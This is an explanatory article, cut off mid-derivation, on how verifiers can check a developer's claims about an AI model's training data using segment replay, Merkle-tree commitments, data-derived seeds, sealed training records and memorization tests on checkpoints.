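# Verifying that declared training data was actually used in a training run

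## What a training-data claim says and what a verifier can examine

Large AI models owe their abilities mostly to the data on which developers train them. A language model trained on many texts about software exploits will probably write exploits better than one trained without them. Customers and regulators therefore want to know what went into a model, and at present they mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Verification of training data is the attempt to put evidence behind that word. One party, the developer, declares which data it used; another, the verifier, does not trust the declaration and looks for ways to confirm or refute it. (Papers in this field often call the two Prover and Verifier.)

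A finished model is a long list of numbers, with no record of the data that produced it. A verifier could repeat the training and compare the results, but this would take as much computing power as the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers together use for training. Researchers have therefore looked for partial checks that require less computation. How much such a check can establish depends on exactly what the developer claimed and how much the verifier may examine.

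### How a training run uses data

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. The developer usually starts with random weights and a dataset of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the training program runs the model on a group of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which shows how steeply the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A setting called the learning rate scales the size of these changes. Each update is called a gradient step, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

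The final weights depend on the order of the training data as well as its content. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and always outputs *w*, each example is a number *x*, and the loss is (*w* − *x*)². The gradient is then 2(*w* − *x*), so with a learning rate of 0.25 every step moves *w* exactly halfway towards *x*. If *w* starts at 0, training on 4 and then 6 moves it to 2 and then to 4. Training on 6 and then 4 moves it to 3 and then to 3.5.

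Real training programs rarely use the bare gradient. An optimizer such as Adam, a common choice, keeps running averages from earlier gradients and uses them to size each move; these averages are the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accordingly write a training step as a function

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the optimizer state and *d* for the batch. Anyone who wants to repeat step *i* needs all three inputs, and also the function itself, with its learning rate and its random choices.

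Developers of large models routinely save copies of the weights during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. A checkpoint must also include the optimizer state and the state of the random-number generator if someone is to resume or repeat training from it. Choi and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on a public collection of web text. The run took 18,000 steps with 491,520 tokens per batch, for a total of about 8.8 billion tokens, or just under one epoch. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps divides such a run into eighteen segments of roughly 490 million tokens each.

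A training transcript is the developer's full record of a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes it as the training data in the order the run used it, the checkpoints, and the metadata needed to reproduce the run (random seed, loss function, and the settings known as hyperparameters). The developer writes the transcript and could falsify it.

The most direct test of a transcript is segment replay. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, runs the declared code on the declared batches, and compares the result with the developer's recorded checkpoint at the end of the segment. In the one-weight model, a replay from 0 on the examples 4 and 6 must end at 4. On real hardware, running the same steps twice gives slightly different results, so the verifier accepts differences up to some tolerance. Because replay takes a lot of compute, the verifier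 replays only a sample of segments.

### Four claims in one sentence

"We trained this model on dataset D" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

- Use: the run trained on at least some of D.
- Completeness: the run trained on all of D.
- Exclusivity: the run trained on nothing outside D.
- Content: D contains what the developer says it contains, for instance web text without exploit code.

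A developer can break completeness by declaring data it never trained on (data subtraction), or exclusivity by training on data it did not declare (data addition). A false description of the data's content leaves no trace in the training. If a file labelled as filtered web text holds exploit code, a replay on that file will still match the checkpoints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls checking the training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. According to the paper, provenance records can show which datasets were eligible for a run, and proofs about the run can show which batches it used.

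Use and exclusivity are the easiest pair of claims to confuse, and the one-weight model shows how they differ. The developer declares the examples 4 and 6, and the verifier tests whether the loss on both fell during training. The losses are 16 and 36 at *w* = 0, and 0 and 4 at the honest end point, *w* = 4, so the test passes. If the run also trained on an undeclared 5 at the end, the weight would finish at 4.5 and the losses on the declared examples would be 0.25 and 2.25. The test would still pass, although the exclusivity claim would be false. A replay of the declared examples would reveal the addition here, because it would end at 4 and the recorded weight is 4.5. In a real run, the addition would have to be large enough to distinguish from hardware noise.

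In the same toy example, a drop in the loss on 4 does not prove that the run trained on 4. Training only on 6 would have given a weight of 3 and reduced the loss on 4 from 16 to 1. Models get better at examples that resemble their training data. A serious test of use therefore requires comparing a declared example with similar data held out of training, and checking for an improvement beyond what the resemblance explains.

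A test can show that declared data was used without showing that no other data was used. Choi and colleagues found this when they added undeclared data to one segment of their GPT-2 run. One version had 50% more text from the same source, and another had 5% program code from GitHub. A test of how well the model had memorized the declared examples gave the same overall result with and without the additions. This is to be expected, since the verifier cannot test examples it does not have. Liu and Sharma make the same point about tests of this kind. A model can overfit to the declared data as expected (doing better on it than on fresh data) and still have been trained on undeclared data, so the tests detect added data at a low rate.

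### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues gave the general task a name, proof-of-training-data (PoTD): any protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier which data produced given weights. Their definition runs as follows. An honest developer trains on dataset *D*\* with settings *M*\* and obtains final weights *W*\*, together with some evidence *J*\* recorded along the way, in practice the checkpoints. The verifier's procedure *V* outputs 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A valid protocol must accept the truth,

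$$\Pr[V(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*) = 1] \geq 1 - \delta_1,$$

and for every false declaration with *D* ≠ *D*\* that an adversary can feasibly compute, it must reject:

$$\Pr[V(D, M, J, W^*) = 0] \geq 1 - \delta_2.$$

Both error rates have to be far below one half. The rate δ₁ is the chance that an honest developer fails the check, for example because noise pushed a replay just outside the tolerance, and δ₂ is the chance that a false declaration passes. A tighter tolerance lowers δ₂ but raises δ₁. The probability that an accepted declaration is false depends on both rates and on the share of developers who lie. With δ₁ at 5% and δ₂ at 20%, about 2% of accepted declarations are false if one developer in ten lies, and about 17% if half of them do.

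The words "every false declaration" make this a demanding standard. Earlier work on proof-of-learning was meant to settle who owns a model, and it only had to resist impostors who spend less computing power than the original training took. Here the adversary is the developer, which has the true transcript. Shavit notes that it may be willing to use twice the computing power of the training run if the extra computation hides what the run produced. Both works treat the developer as a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to appear compliant.

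Taken literally, *D* ≠ *D*\* also covers a change to a single example. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier using far less compute than the original training run will almost certainly miss a deviation of a few data points. They aim to detect deviations that affect a substantial fraction of the data, and they call their methods heuristics rather than proofs. Shavit had earlier defined a closely related problem, which also covers hyperparameters, and included a tolerance in the definition. A transcript counts as false only if it differs from the true one by more than a set number of inserted or deleted examples, or by more than a set distance in the hyperparameters. Shavit's definition seems more honest because it requires whoever sets up the audit to state how large a discrepancy it is supposed to catch.

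A protocol that works from transcripts has to secure two properties, which Choi and colleagues call uniqueness and faithfulness.

Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would yield the same weights if honestly trained on. The one-weight model lacks this property. Starting from 0, a single training step on the example 8 also ends at *w* = 4, so a replay would confirm either the declaration "4 and 6" or the declaration "8". Large networks are much less ambiguous, but a developer that is free to choose its starting weights and data order can still make false declarations that match the final weights. In the crudest case, it declares that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. The protocol must therefore restrict which runs are acceptable, chiefly by tying the starting weights and data order to a rule that the developer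 cannot change afterwards.

Faithfulness means that the checkpoints come from real training on the declared data, and that the verifier can detect when they do not. For example, a transcript of the toy run might list the weights 0, 3 and 4 for the examples 4 and 6. The first and last weights are correct, but a training step on 4 does not change the weight from 0 to 3. Replay tests faithfulness but does little to establish uniqueness, since a transcript can give a consistent account of a run that never took place.

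### Which rule needs which claim

Whether a verifier needs all four claims depends on the rule the developer was supposed to follow. Choi and colleagues list six purposes for checking a transcript, each with the developer's likely motive for lying and what would count as success for the verifier. The last column here adds the claim at stake to their list.

| What the verifier wants to know | Why a developer might lie | What a successful test detects | Claim at stake |
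|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run use data of a forbidden kind, such as exploit code? | To avoid scrutiny by denying an ability | A set proportion of extra examples from a different source, on top of the declared ones | Exclusivity |
| Did the run use more data than a reporting limit allows? | To stay below the threshold for oversight | Training on more than *k* times the declared number of examples | Exclusivity |
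| Did the run start from an earlier model's weights? | To hide earlier data and computation, or to save cost by copying | A starting point that does not fit the rule for random initialization | Exclusivity, extended to earlier runs |
| Does the model have a backdoor, an unlikely input that triggers forbidden behaviour? | To hide abilities or keep secret access | Suspicious material, through an audit of the code and data | Content |
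| Did the run use at least the required amount of data, for example for safety training? | To save computation or skip required data | Training on less than a fraction *c* of the declared examples | Completeness |
| Did the run use one particular example, such as a copyrighted text? | To use protected or uncurated material | That single example | Exclusivity, for one item |

Four of the six rows depend on exclusivity, and plain use, the easiest claim to support, settles none of them. The rows also differ in how precise a test they need. A coarse check is enough for a limit on the total amount of data, since a violation worth hiding will usually be large, but a copyright question may depend on one document. Choi and colleagues say that their methods miss small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

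### Who has asked for such checks

Shavit's 2023 framework addresses the difficulty of regulating AI training when beneficial and criminal models can be trained on the same hardware, in runs that differ at most in their code and data. A government that sees only chips and buildings must restrict both kinds of training or allow both. He compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can supply reactors or bombs, and states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency the job of checking which. In his design, chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers keep a transcript of every run, and governments track who owns the chips. An inspector who finds a snapshot asks for the transcript that accounts for it and then checks whether that run obeyed the rules. The rules could concern the total computation, the share of reinforcement learning, test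 scores, or properties of the data such as the presence of exploit code. He intends the framework both for governments overseeing companies at home and for states checking one another.

Most later proposals focus on relations between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into four goals: confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing are described accurately, that they have the required properties, that known data centers host no undeclared uses, and that no hidden data centers exist. These goals roughly match the four claims about data. Accurate description covers use and completeness, and required properties cover content. The two searches for undeclared computing support exclusivity from outside the transcript, because training on secret data requires chips.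 An appendix also extends faithfulness and uniqueness from training runs to computing jobs in general. The paper's hypothetical rules include safety practices for training data and limits on the use of weapons data. A rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data falls within the paper's scope, but a rule about 100% of it may not, because a small amount of computation would be enough to break it.

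In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China already require developers to self-report, but says these requirements do not replace external verification.

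The proposals of 2026 are more specific. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how a verifier could capture, hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data center, so that the operator can later show that its declared workloads account for all of it. The paper deliberately leaves open whether those workloads obey any rule. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. And after leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development, the hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), named three examples of claims worth making provable, one of them that training follows agreed code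 and data. (Amodo builds verification systems, so it has a stake in the demand.)

Practice lags behind these ambitions. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on verifying AI development. The organizers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), mainly describes work on inference, that is, proving which model is running and what it outputs. It presents assurance of the training process as a direction for future research.

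### What the verifier may look at

At the lowest level of access, the verifier has only the finished model, either through a query interface or as a file of weights. It can run membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular example was in the training data, but only on examples it already holds. It also has no earlier state of the model for comparison. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, concludes that evidence from a final model's behaviour does not by itself establish that the provider followed the declared process. Such evidence can support a claim of use, but it is weak evidence of completeness and almost none of exclusivity.

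Checkpoints let a verifier compare the model before and after each segment of training. If the verifier also knows which data belongs to each segment, it can measure whether the model improved on those examples just when the developer says it trained on them. It can also measure how far the weights moved in each segment, since an unusually large move may indicate undeclared data. A few developers voluntarily publish both the checkpoints and the exact data order. The research group EleutherAI did so for its Pythia language models, which allowed Choi and colleagues to try their tests on models they had not trained.

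The full transcript, including code, seeds and optimizer state, gives the verifier the most information and lets it replay segments of the run. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce those segments, and the developer has to reveal its data, weights and code, which are probably its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep these secrets safe. Rival companies are unlikely to accept that assumption, and rival states are even less likely to.

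If both sides trust a cluster, the developer can permit checks there that it would otherwise refuse, although the verifier sees less than it would with a full transcript. In Shavit's version, the cluster has no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript, short values that fix its contents without revealing them. Later it loads the real data, code and checkpoints into the cluster, where a program confirms that they match the hashes, carries out the replay and reports whether both steps succeeded. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but add that physical inspections can often stand in for missing technology. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things that still need to be built.

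Some newer schemes try to let a verifier with limited access check more by having the training program record evidence as it runs. Liu and Sharma's system writes a signed chain of records during training. They say a verifier with the chain and the final weights can check that a given test set was not in the training data, but checking the training data itself still requires the developer to disclose it. Both their chain and Shavit's hashes require the developer to commit to its record before it knows what the verifier will test. Otherwise, the developer could prepare data and checkpoints to suit the test.

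## Committing to the dataset and its order before training

The developer commits to its dataset before training by publishing a short value computed from the data. Choi and colleagues also derive the starting weights and the data order from such a value. Changing the data afterwards would then change the starting weights and the order, so the developer would also have to account for a different training run.

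### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any size into an output of fixed size, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, outputs 256 bits (32 bytes). The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer that has published a file's hash cannot later present a different file in its place.

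A single hash of the whole dataset would work as a commitment, but the verifier would need the whole dataset to check anything against it. A Merkle tree avoids this. For four documents A, B, C and D, the developer builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each document, which gives four hashes: *h*(A), *h*(B), *h*(C) and *h*(D).
2. It joins *h*(A) to *h*(B) and hashes the result, which gives *h*(AB). It does the same with *h*(C) and *h*(D), which gives *h*(CD).
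3. It joins *h*(AB) to *h*(CD) and hashes the result. This last hash is the root, and the developer publishes it.

To prove later that document C belongs to the dataset, the developer gives the verifier C, *h*(D) and *h*(AB), but not A, B or D themselves. The verifier hashes C, combines that hash with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), combines *h*(CD) with *h*(AB), and compares the result with the published root. If the developer has altered even a single letter of C, the comparison fails.

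Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A billion is just under 2³⁰, so a membership proof for a billion documents takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The proof also shows the document's position in the list, because the verifier must know whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right.

A bare hash can leak what is in the dataset, because anyone who suspects that it contains a certain web page can hash the page and look for a match among the document hashes. To prevent this, the developer can attach a secret random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it, and reveal the salt only together with the document.

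A developer also has to give its commitment to someone who can vouch for the date, because otherwise it could prepare several roots in private and later reveal whichever one suits it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* allows for a notary, such as a public registry, that records the dataset's root before training starts, along with hashes of the starting weights and the training rules.

### What the commitment has to cover

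The data a model trains on depends on both the raw text and how developers process it. They filter documents, convert them to tokens, join and cut them into sequences of equal length (a step called packing), and draw on some sources more often than others. If the commitment omits any of these choices, the declaration could be false or useless.

| Choice | What it decides | What can go wrong if the commitment omits it |
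|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which documents drop out before training | The developer declares documents that its filter removed, which is a hidden data subtraction, or later claims that a filter removed forbidden ones |
| Tokenization | Which numbers stand for the text | An honest replay of the same text misses the recorded checkpoint, and a dishonest developer can blame any mismatch on the tokenizer |
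| Packing | Which documents share a sequence, and where each one falls in the run | The verifier looks for traces of a document in the wrong segment |
| Mixture weights | How often the run draws on each source | A model trained heavily on code passes for one that saw a little |
| Number of epochs | How many times the run repeats the data | The developer understates the total amount of training |

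Mixture weights change a model's abilities without changing the list of files. If a dataset has 900 GB of web text and 100 GB of code, and the run uses everything once, code makes up 10% of the training. If the run uses each code file five times instead, the share rises to about 36%, but the Merkle root of the files stays the same.

Committing to the finished token sequences would fix both tokenization and packing, but a verifier would then have trouble tracing a sequence back to its source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* preserves this link by hashing each example together with its source, its licence and a hash of the code that prepared it. A separate manifest lists the filters, the rules for shuffling and for choosing seeds, whether the run may draw an example more than once, and the budget of epochs and batches. It can also include quotas, such as a limit on one language's share of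 an epoch.

### A seed derived from the data

Even with all of this on record, the developer would still be free to choose the starting weights and the order of the examples. Choi and colleagues remove that freedom by calculating a random seed from the dataset itself:

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,H(d_n)\,\|\,r\big)$$

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the examples in their listed order, *H* is a public hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. By changing *r*, the developer can run several experiments on the same data with different seeds.

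The seed then goes into two publicly known pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a short seed into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. One generator produces the starting weights. The other shuffles the examples to set the training order. The developer holds out the last examples in that order as the validation set, so the developer cannot hand-pick them.

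A verifier who has the data, or only the hashes, can recompute the seed and check that the first checkpoint matches the weights generated from it. If it doesn't, the verifier rejects the transcript at once, whereas most other checks only mark a segment for replay. The list of hashes for a billion examples takes up 32 GB. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree instead, so that the developer has to reveal only the examples the verifier needs.

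If the developer now changes one bit of one example, that example's hash changes, which changes the input to the outer hash and therefore the seed. The two generators then produce starting weights and an order unrelated to the original ones. Even a thousand examples can be arranged in 1,000! ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits, so an edit has practically no chance of leaving the order roughly as it was.

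The seed rule blocks two known types of deception. In one, the developer picks a convenient starting point and passes it off as random. In the other, it invents or rearranges examples to suit the current weights, so that each training step moves the weights where the developer wants. Under the rule, the developer has to settle all the data before it learns the starting weights and the order, and it can find out what the weights will be when each example is used only by training. If it then edits an example to suit those weights, the seed changes and the run no longer passes through them.

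In the one-weight model from the previous section, suppose the seed for the examples 4 and 6 gives a start of 0. Without the seed rule, the developer could instead declare the single example 8, which leads to the same final weight of 4. With the rule, declaring 8 produces a different start between −1 and 1, say 0.6, and the run ends at 4.3. The developer could try 8.001, 8.002 and so on, getting a new start each time, and would land within 0.01 of the target after about 50 tries. Guessing works here because only one weight has to match. GPT-2 has 124 million weights that must all match at once, so guessing is hopeless unless training brings different starts to nearly the same final weights.

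Any trivial edit to the data also gives the developer a new seed, so the 32-bit limit on the developer's number does not really cap the guessing at about 4.3 billion tries. The protection comes from how little each guess achieves.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning treats the hash function as a random oracle (an idealized function whose outputs are perfectly random), which no real hash function is. They note that the seed would not stop someone who could make examples that push the weights in a chosen direction whatever the weights are, although nobody currently knows how to make such examples. They add that the seed does not prevent data addition, because a developer can slip undeclared batches between the declared ones.

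The verifier also cannot confirm the order example by example. The statistical test, which relies on what each checkpoint has memorized, shows only whether the run used an example in its assigned segment. With one checkpoint per epoch, every example would fall in the same segment under any order, so the protocol requires at least two checkpoints per epoch. The GPT-2 run had eighteen segments in just under one epoch, so a random order would put an example in the right segment about one time in eighteen. The test cannot detect rearrangements within a segment, but replaying the segment may reveal them if they shift the weights by more than the tolerance.

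When the data arrives in instalments and the developer trains on each before it has the next, it can compute a new seed for each instalment and continue training in the resulting order. This works only if each instalment is large. Five examples have just 120 possible orders, so a developer could make small edits to them until the resulting seed gave the order it wanted. The protection also seems somewhat weaker than in a single run, because the developer knows the current weights when it assembles the next instalment and lacks only the position of each example. The scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the run produces its own data as it goes.

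### One set of weights, two datasets

The seed rule is meant to ensure uniqueness, meaning that no second dataset, when trained on honestly from its own seed, leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument about a developer who keeps the data sequence fixed and tries one random start after another, hoping to finish within a distance *r* of some chosen target weights *A*.

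The argument relies on a symmetry of neural networks. Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs *u*₁σ(*v*₁*x*) + *u*₂σ(*v*₂*x*), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping the two units changes the list of weights from (*u*₁, *v*₁, *u*₂, *v*₂) to (*u*₂, *v*₂, *u*₁, *v*₁) but does not change the output for any *x*. A layer of 100 hidden units has 100! such rearrangements, a number with 158 digits.

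Training preserves the symmetry. If it leads from the start *W*₀ to the end point *W*, it also leads from a rearranged *W*₀ to the correspondingly rearranged *W*. The usual methods of random initialization make *W*₀ and its rearrangements equally likely, so the rearranged end points are equally likely too. Now suppose that these end points all lie more than 2*r* apart. If one of them, *B*, is within *r* of the target, then for any other end point *C*

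$$\|A - C\| \;\geq\; \|C - B\| - \|A - B\| \;>\; 2r - r = r.$$

At most one end point is therefore close enough to the target. If the number of end points grows faster than any polynomial in the number of weights, so does the number of starting points the developer has to try, and each try requires a training run.

The argument fails when the end points coincide. A model with a single linear layer that can fit its data exactly has a loss with one lowest point, and training finishes near that point from any start. A developer can then construct altered datasets, each with its own properly generated start, that lead to approximately the same model. The one-weight model is an example. After twenty steps on the example 4, less than a millionth of the original distance to 4 remains, so the start hardly matters. The other counterexample, a two-layer network trained on data whose labels are all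 0, always ends with every weight at zero, so rearranging the weights has no effect.

Choi and colleagues leave open which general assumption would exclude such cases. For a particular model, a verifier can estimate the distances by rearranging the weight matrices and measuring how far they end up from the originals. Even then, the argument holds the data fixed, while a dishonest developer could also vary the data. The argument also does not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model rather than from random weights. A developer who fine-tunes can commit to a hash of the existing model, but only the random data order hinders a false declaration.

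Research on machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, has produced a dispute about whether anyone can prove what data a model was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) says a model could have come from a dataset if some sequence of the dataset's examples, with matching checkpoints, leads to the final weights under the training rule. This definition allows the examples to appear in any order, although the paper notes that future work could restrict it. Researchers have since forged transcripts that show small networks training on data that was never used to train them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if such transcripts withstood scrutiny, it would be doubtful that anyone could determine exactly what data a model had learned from.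 The same paper notes that a developer who forges a transcript must pass off the remaining mismatch in a replay as hardware and software noise. A generous tolerance for mismatch therefore makes forgery easier.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) is more hopeful for auditors. According to the paper, substitute batches can often reproduce the original gradients with high precision, but the set of such batches is "vanishingly small in data space". An auditor might therefore recognize them by running statistical tests on the developer's declared batches.

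These positions are compatible. If suitable batches are extremely rare, nobody will come across one by accident, but a developer that searches for one may still succeed. The timing of the developer's choice probably matters most, because a developer can look for substitutes only if it already knows the weights and is still free to arrange the data. The seed rule removes that freedom, and Choi and colleagues say that this is why their rule excludes the forgeries on small networks. Without a prior commitment, a transcript that matches the weights may show only one of several possible histories of the model. Committing in advance makes a second history hard to find by any published method, at least for large nonlinear networks, but nobody has proved that one cannot exist.

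### Sealing the record before the draw

After committing to the dataset, the developer must also commit to its transcript before it learns which segments the verifier will replay. Otherwise, it would need to train honestly only in those segments.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. Before training, the customer and provider commit to the dataset's Merkle root and to a specification of the base model and settings. At every step, the provider writes a record containing hashes of the training state before and after the step, a fingerprint of the specification, the batch and its place in the dataset, and a link to the previous record. When training ends, the provider seals the run by publishing a Merkle root of all the records and a hash of the final weights. Once the auditor has acknowledged the seal, any edit to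 a record would change the root.

In small supplementary checks, Xia and colleagues left individual items out of the records to see what the audit would miss. When they left out the batch, batches from outside the committed dataset passed. Without the specification's fingerprint, a provider could swap the base model undetected, and without the checkpoint, it could forge the last block's checkpoint. The batch result matters most here because it means that a dataset root does not constrain the training data unless every step's record refers back to it. Their prototype for a model with 7 billion weights checks each batch's hash and position but includes no proof that the batch belongs to the committed dataset.

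After the seal, the auditor selects steps to check using random numbers from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. If the auditor generated the numbers privately, the provider would have to trust that the draw was fair, and outsiders would have to trust that the auditor had not leaked it in advance. A beacon largely removes both worries. Xia and colleagues choose drand, whose operators produce each value jointly, so nobody can predict it as long as enough of them are honest. The auditor takes the first value published after the seal and hashes it together with the last hash in the chain of records. The result determines which steps to check, and anyone can repeat the calculation later.

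The beacon helps only if the provider gets a single draw. If each draw had a 90% chance of exposing a false record, a provider that could choose among ten seals or ten beacon values would have a 65% chance of finding at least one draw that missed it. Before training starts, the protocol therefore fixes the rule for choosing the beacon value. The 7-billion-weight prototype uses random numbers generated locally after the seal instead of a beacon, so an outsider has no independent evidence of when the seal was made.

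A scientist who commits to a run's checkpoints only at the end must store all of them until then. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking scientific models, proposes that the scientist commit after each epoch to a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. Randomness generated only afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then selects segments for checking, and the scientist deletes the rest. In the paper's tests on models of up to about 500,000 weights, this needed 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint.

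Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in sealing by epoch. The total number of draws is known in advance, so once all have appeared, the scientist can fabricate the rest of the run without risk. With ten draws spread at random, the last falls on average about 91% of the way through, which leaves the final 9% unprotected. They suggest deciding independently for each segment, with a set probability, whether to check it, so that the scientist can't predict later draws from earlier ones. They have not implemented the ledger, and their experiments made all the draws at the start of each run.

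Their protocol also does not yet require the committed segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. A scientist could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. Comparing hashes would detect this, since each segment's final weights should equal the next segment's starting weights, and the last segment's final weights should equal those of the submitted model.

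A commitment by itself proves only that the declaration has not changed since the developer made it, so the declaration may still be entirely false. A developer can commit to a harmless dataset, train on something else, and seal a series of invented checkpoints. The hashes will all match because the developer computed them from the false record. The seed rule does not prevent this, because it requires only that the invented run begin with the right weights, which the developer can generate without training.

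## Testing each checkpoint for memory of the declared data

A developer that seals invented checkpoints is relying on the verifier not to replay the segments that contain them. This has a decent chance of working, because a verifier can replay only a few segments. Choi and colleagues designed a test that takes less compute, so a verifier can run it on every segment. It only requires running the model on a small sample of text and recording the losses. The test works because, for some time after training on a piece of data, a model fits it better than similar data it has not seen. As far as Choi and colleagues know, nobody had documented this effect before.

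### A trace that fades

The one-weight model shows the effect. Suppose the weight is 2 and the next example is 6. The training step moves the weight to 4, which cuts the loss on 6 from 16 to 4. Two more steps, both on an example with value 2, move the weight to 3 and then to 2.5, and the loss on 6 rises to 9 and then to 12.25. The 6 contributes to the weight with a factor of one half right after its own step, a quarter after the next step, and an eighth after the last.

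Choi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their GPT-2 run. At every checkpoint, they compared the average loss on each segment's data with that on held-out data. A segment's loss was furthest below the held-out loss at the checkpoint right after that segment, and the gap then shrank gradually. The pattern did not appear when they scored a run with a different data order against the same segments, so it comes from the order of training rather than from the text itself. A run that went through the data twice, in a new random order each time, showed the effect in both epochs.

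In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tracked the effect step by step. While training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, they replaced nine whole batches with fresh ones, one at every 10% of training from 10% to 90%. They compared this model with a sister model that was not trained on those batches. In the cases they plot, the loss on a batch dropped at once, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then gradually rose back to the sister model's level. They suspect the delay comes from the optimizer, whose running averages keep applying a batch's gradient for a while.

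How long the trace lasts determines how far apart the checkpoints can be. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a model with 100 million weights. The model's advantage on past data was largest for text it had seen about 0.15 billion tokens earlier, and it shrank substantially between 1 and 5 billion tokens. The GPT-2 segments are 0.49 billion tokens each, well below the distance at which the advantage shrank substantially.

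Memory of the data fades because later training pulls the weights in other directions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) broke down how the loss on memorized sequences changed during the training of Pythia models. For sequences that occurred many times in the data, it traced forgetting to other training data that counteracted the memorization.

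### Scoring one example

Some texts are easier to predict than others, so a low loss on a declared example proves little. Choi and colleagues first subtract the loss from the average loss on a validation set *D*ᵥ, which the model has not trained on. The result is the memorization score of example *d* at weights *W*:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \operatorname*{average}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

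The score rises as the model gets better at *d* than at held-out text. It still mixes memory with ease, so they then take the change in the score over one segment, the memorization delta:

$$\Delta(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 over a segment. The loss on a standard software licence, which the model already predicts well, falls from 1.00 to 0.98. Its score is 2.20 both times and its delta is 0, so there is no sign that the segment contained it. The loss on a difficult poem falls from 4.00 to 3.90. Its score rises from −0.80 to −0.72, a delta of 0.08, which is what recent training on the poem would produce.

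Licences can cause false positives in these tests. Bordt and Pawelczyk took 1,000 sequences that an earlier model had memorized, many of them licences and other boilerplate, and removed every verbatim copy from a new model's training data. The new model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. A test that treated such completions as proof of training would have been wrong about most of the 1,000 sequences.

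### Bounding the share of a segment that the developer skipped

A single delta is too noisy to settle anything, because the deltas of trained and untrained examples overlap. Choi and colleagues therefore look at how a sample of declared examples ranks against the validation examples. They choose a small share *p*, for instance 10%, and find the cutoff below which the lowest 10% of validation deltas lie. The fraction below quantile, FBQ, is the share of a set of examples whose deltas fall under that cutoff. (In the paper's printed formula the inequality points the other way, but the explanation beside it and the results fit this version.)

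For the validation set itself, FBQ is about *p* by construction. If the model trained on the declared examples, most of their deltas have moved up, and far fewer than 10% should be under the cutoff. The bound on skipped data follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose the developer secretly skipped a share κ of segment Π*ᵢ*.
2. The model has seen neither the skipped examples nor the validation examples, so both should fall under the cutoff equally often.
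3. The other examples, a share 1 − κ, fall under it at some lower rate *q*.
4. The segment as a whole therefore has FBQ(Π*ᵢ*) = (1 − κ)*q* + κ · FBQ(*D*ᵥ).
5. The first term cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves FBQ(Π*ᵢ*) ≥ κ · FBQ(*D*ᵥ).

Dividing by FBQ(*D*ᵥ) gives the measure they call λ:

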